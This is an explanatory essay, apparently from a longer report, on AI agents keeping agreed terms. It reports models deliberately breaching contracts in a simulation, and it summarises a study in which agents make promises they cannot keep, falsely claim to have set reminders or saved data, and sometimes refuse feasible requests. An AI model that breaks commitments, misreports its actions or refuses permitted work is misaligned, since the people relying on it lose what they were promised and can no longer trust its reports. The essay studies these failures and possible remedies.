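Developers' published guidelines partly cover whether an agent should keep to agreed terms. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation without representing that party's interests. The constitution also lists doing what one has said one will do among the standards of good professional work. OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by who gave them and by default gives no authority to text that arrives through documents or tools. This stops a counterparty from giving the agent orders, but doesn't settle whether the agent owes that party anything. None of these passages covers a principal ordering the agent to break an agreed term. Claude Opus 5's deliberate breaches in ContractSim also suggest that a published standard doesn't ensure the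 behaviour it describes.

### Breaking a promise and paying for it

Some economists and lawyers argue that a breach can be the right choice. Suppose a company offers North 5,000 euros for a week with the microscope, and the loan would spoil samples worth 2,000 euros to East. If North breaks T4 and pays East 2,000 euros, North is 3,000 euros better off and East is no worse off. Lawyers call this an efficient breach, and an agent that never considered it would miss such gains.

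The calculation depends on what East's samples are worth, which only East knows, and North's agent has a reason to guess low. North could also ask for East's consent, which T4 allows, and East could then bargain for part of the 3,000 euros. On Owens's view that a promise gives the other person authority, North takes that choice from East by breaking the promise without asking, even if it pays full compensation. Defenders of efficient breach can reply that East may answer too late or demand the whole gain.

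The parties can avoid much of this dispute by agreeing in advance on a price for withdrawal. Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser studied such contracts between software agents in 2001. An agent that withdraws and pays the agreed price has kept to the contract.

Efficient breach can't justify the customer keeping the last payment in ContractSim. The customer already had the food, so it gained only what the caterer lost, and it paid no compensation. The caterer that stopped delivering when its costs rose has a better argument, since the ingredients might have cost more than the meals were worth. But it didn't know how much the customer valued the meals, and it offered no compensation for those it didn't deliver.

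### Promises that no one can carry out

A loyal and willing agent can still make a promise it has no means of keeping. If West's agent writes, "I'll remind everyone the day before the payment is due," it needs some way to start running again that day, but many agents run only when someone messages them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or software could fulfil it. The agent may lack the ability, may not be running at the right time, or may have promised that someone it can't direct will do something, such as a colleague making a call.

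Unlike a breach, an empty commitment can be detected at once by comparing the message with what the agent can do. Tang and colleagues gave models 293 requests, such as to remind the user to pay the rent or tell them when a job finishes. They also counted two related failures, in which the agent either promises a reminder but doesn't use the reminder tool it has, or reports that it has set a reminder when it hasn't.

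Without tools or any information about their own limits, four small models with public weights failed in 45.9 per cent of responses. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4 per cent, because it usually explained that it couldn't do what the user wanted. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses, including its own. It tended to overcount the small models' failures, but after a correction based on human labels, their failure rate is still at least 31.5 per cent.

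The researchers tried three remedies on the small models: giving the agent plain facts about when it runs and what it can do, firmly instructing it to use the right tool or decline, and having software check each reply and make the model rewrite bad ones.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduling tool | Refusals of feasible requests, with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 15% | 7% |
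| Facts | 25% | 15% | 9% |
| Instructions | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Check and rewrite | 3% | 2% | 8% |

The last row somewhat overstates how well rewriting works, because the same checker chose the replies to rewrite and graded the results. Rewriting removes the false promise, so the user at least knows to make other arrangements, but it doesn't set the missing reminder.

In 10.4 per cent of responses, the small models with a memory tool claimed an action they hadn't taken, typically that they had saved a preference when they had never called the tool. Such false claims could undermine a shared record. If North's agent tells the other groups that it has entered their amendment in the record, they should check the record before relying on that claim.
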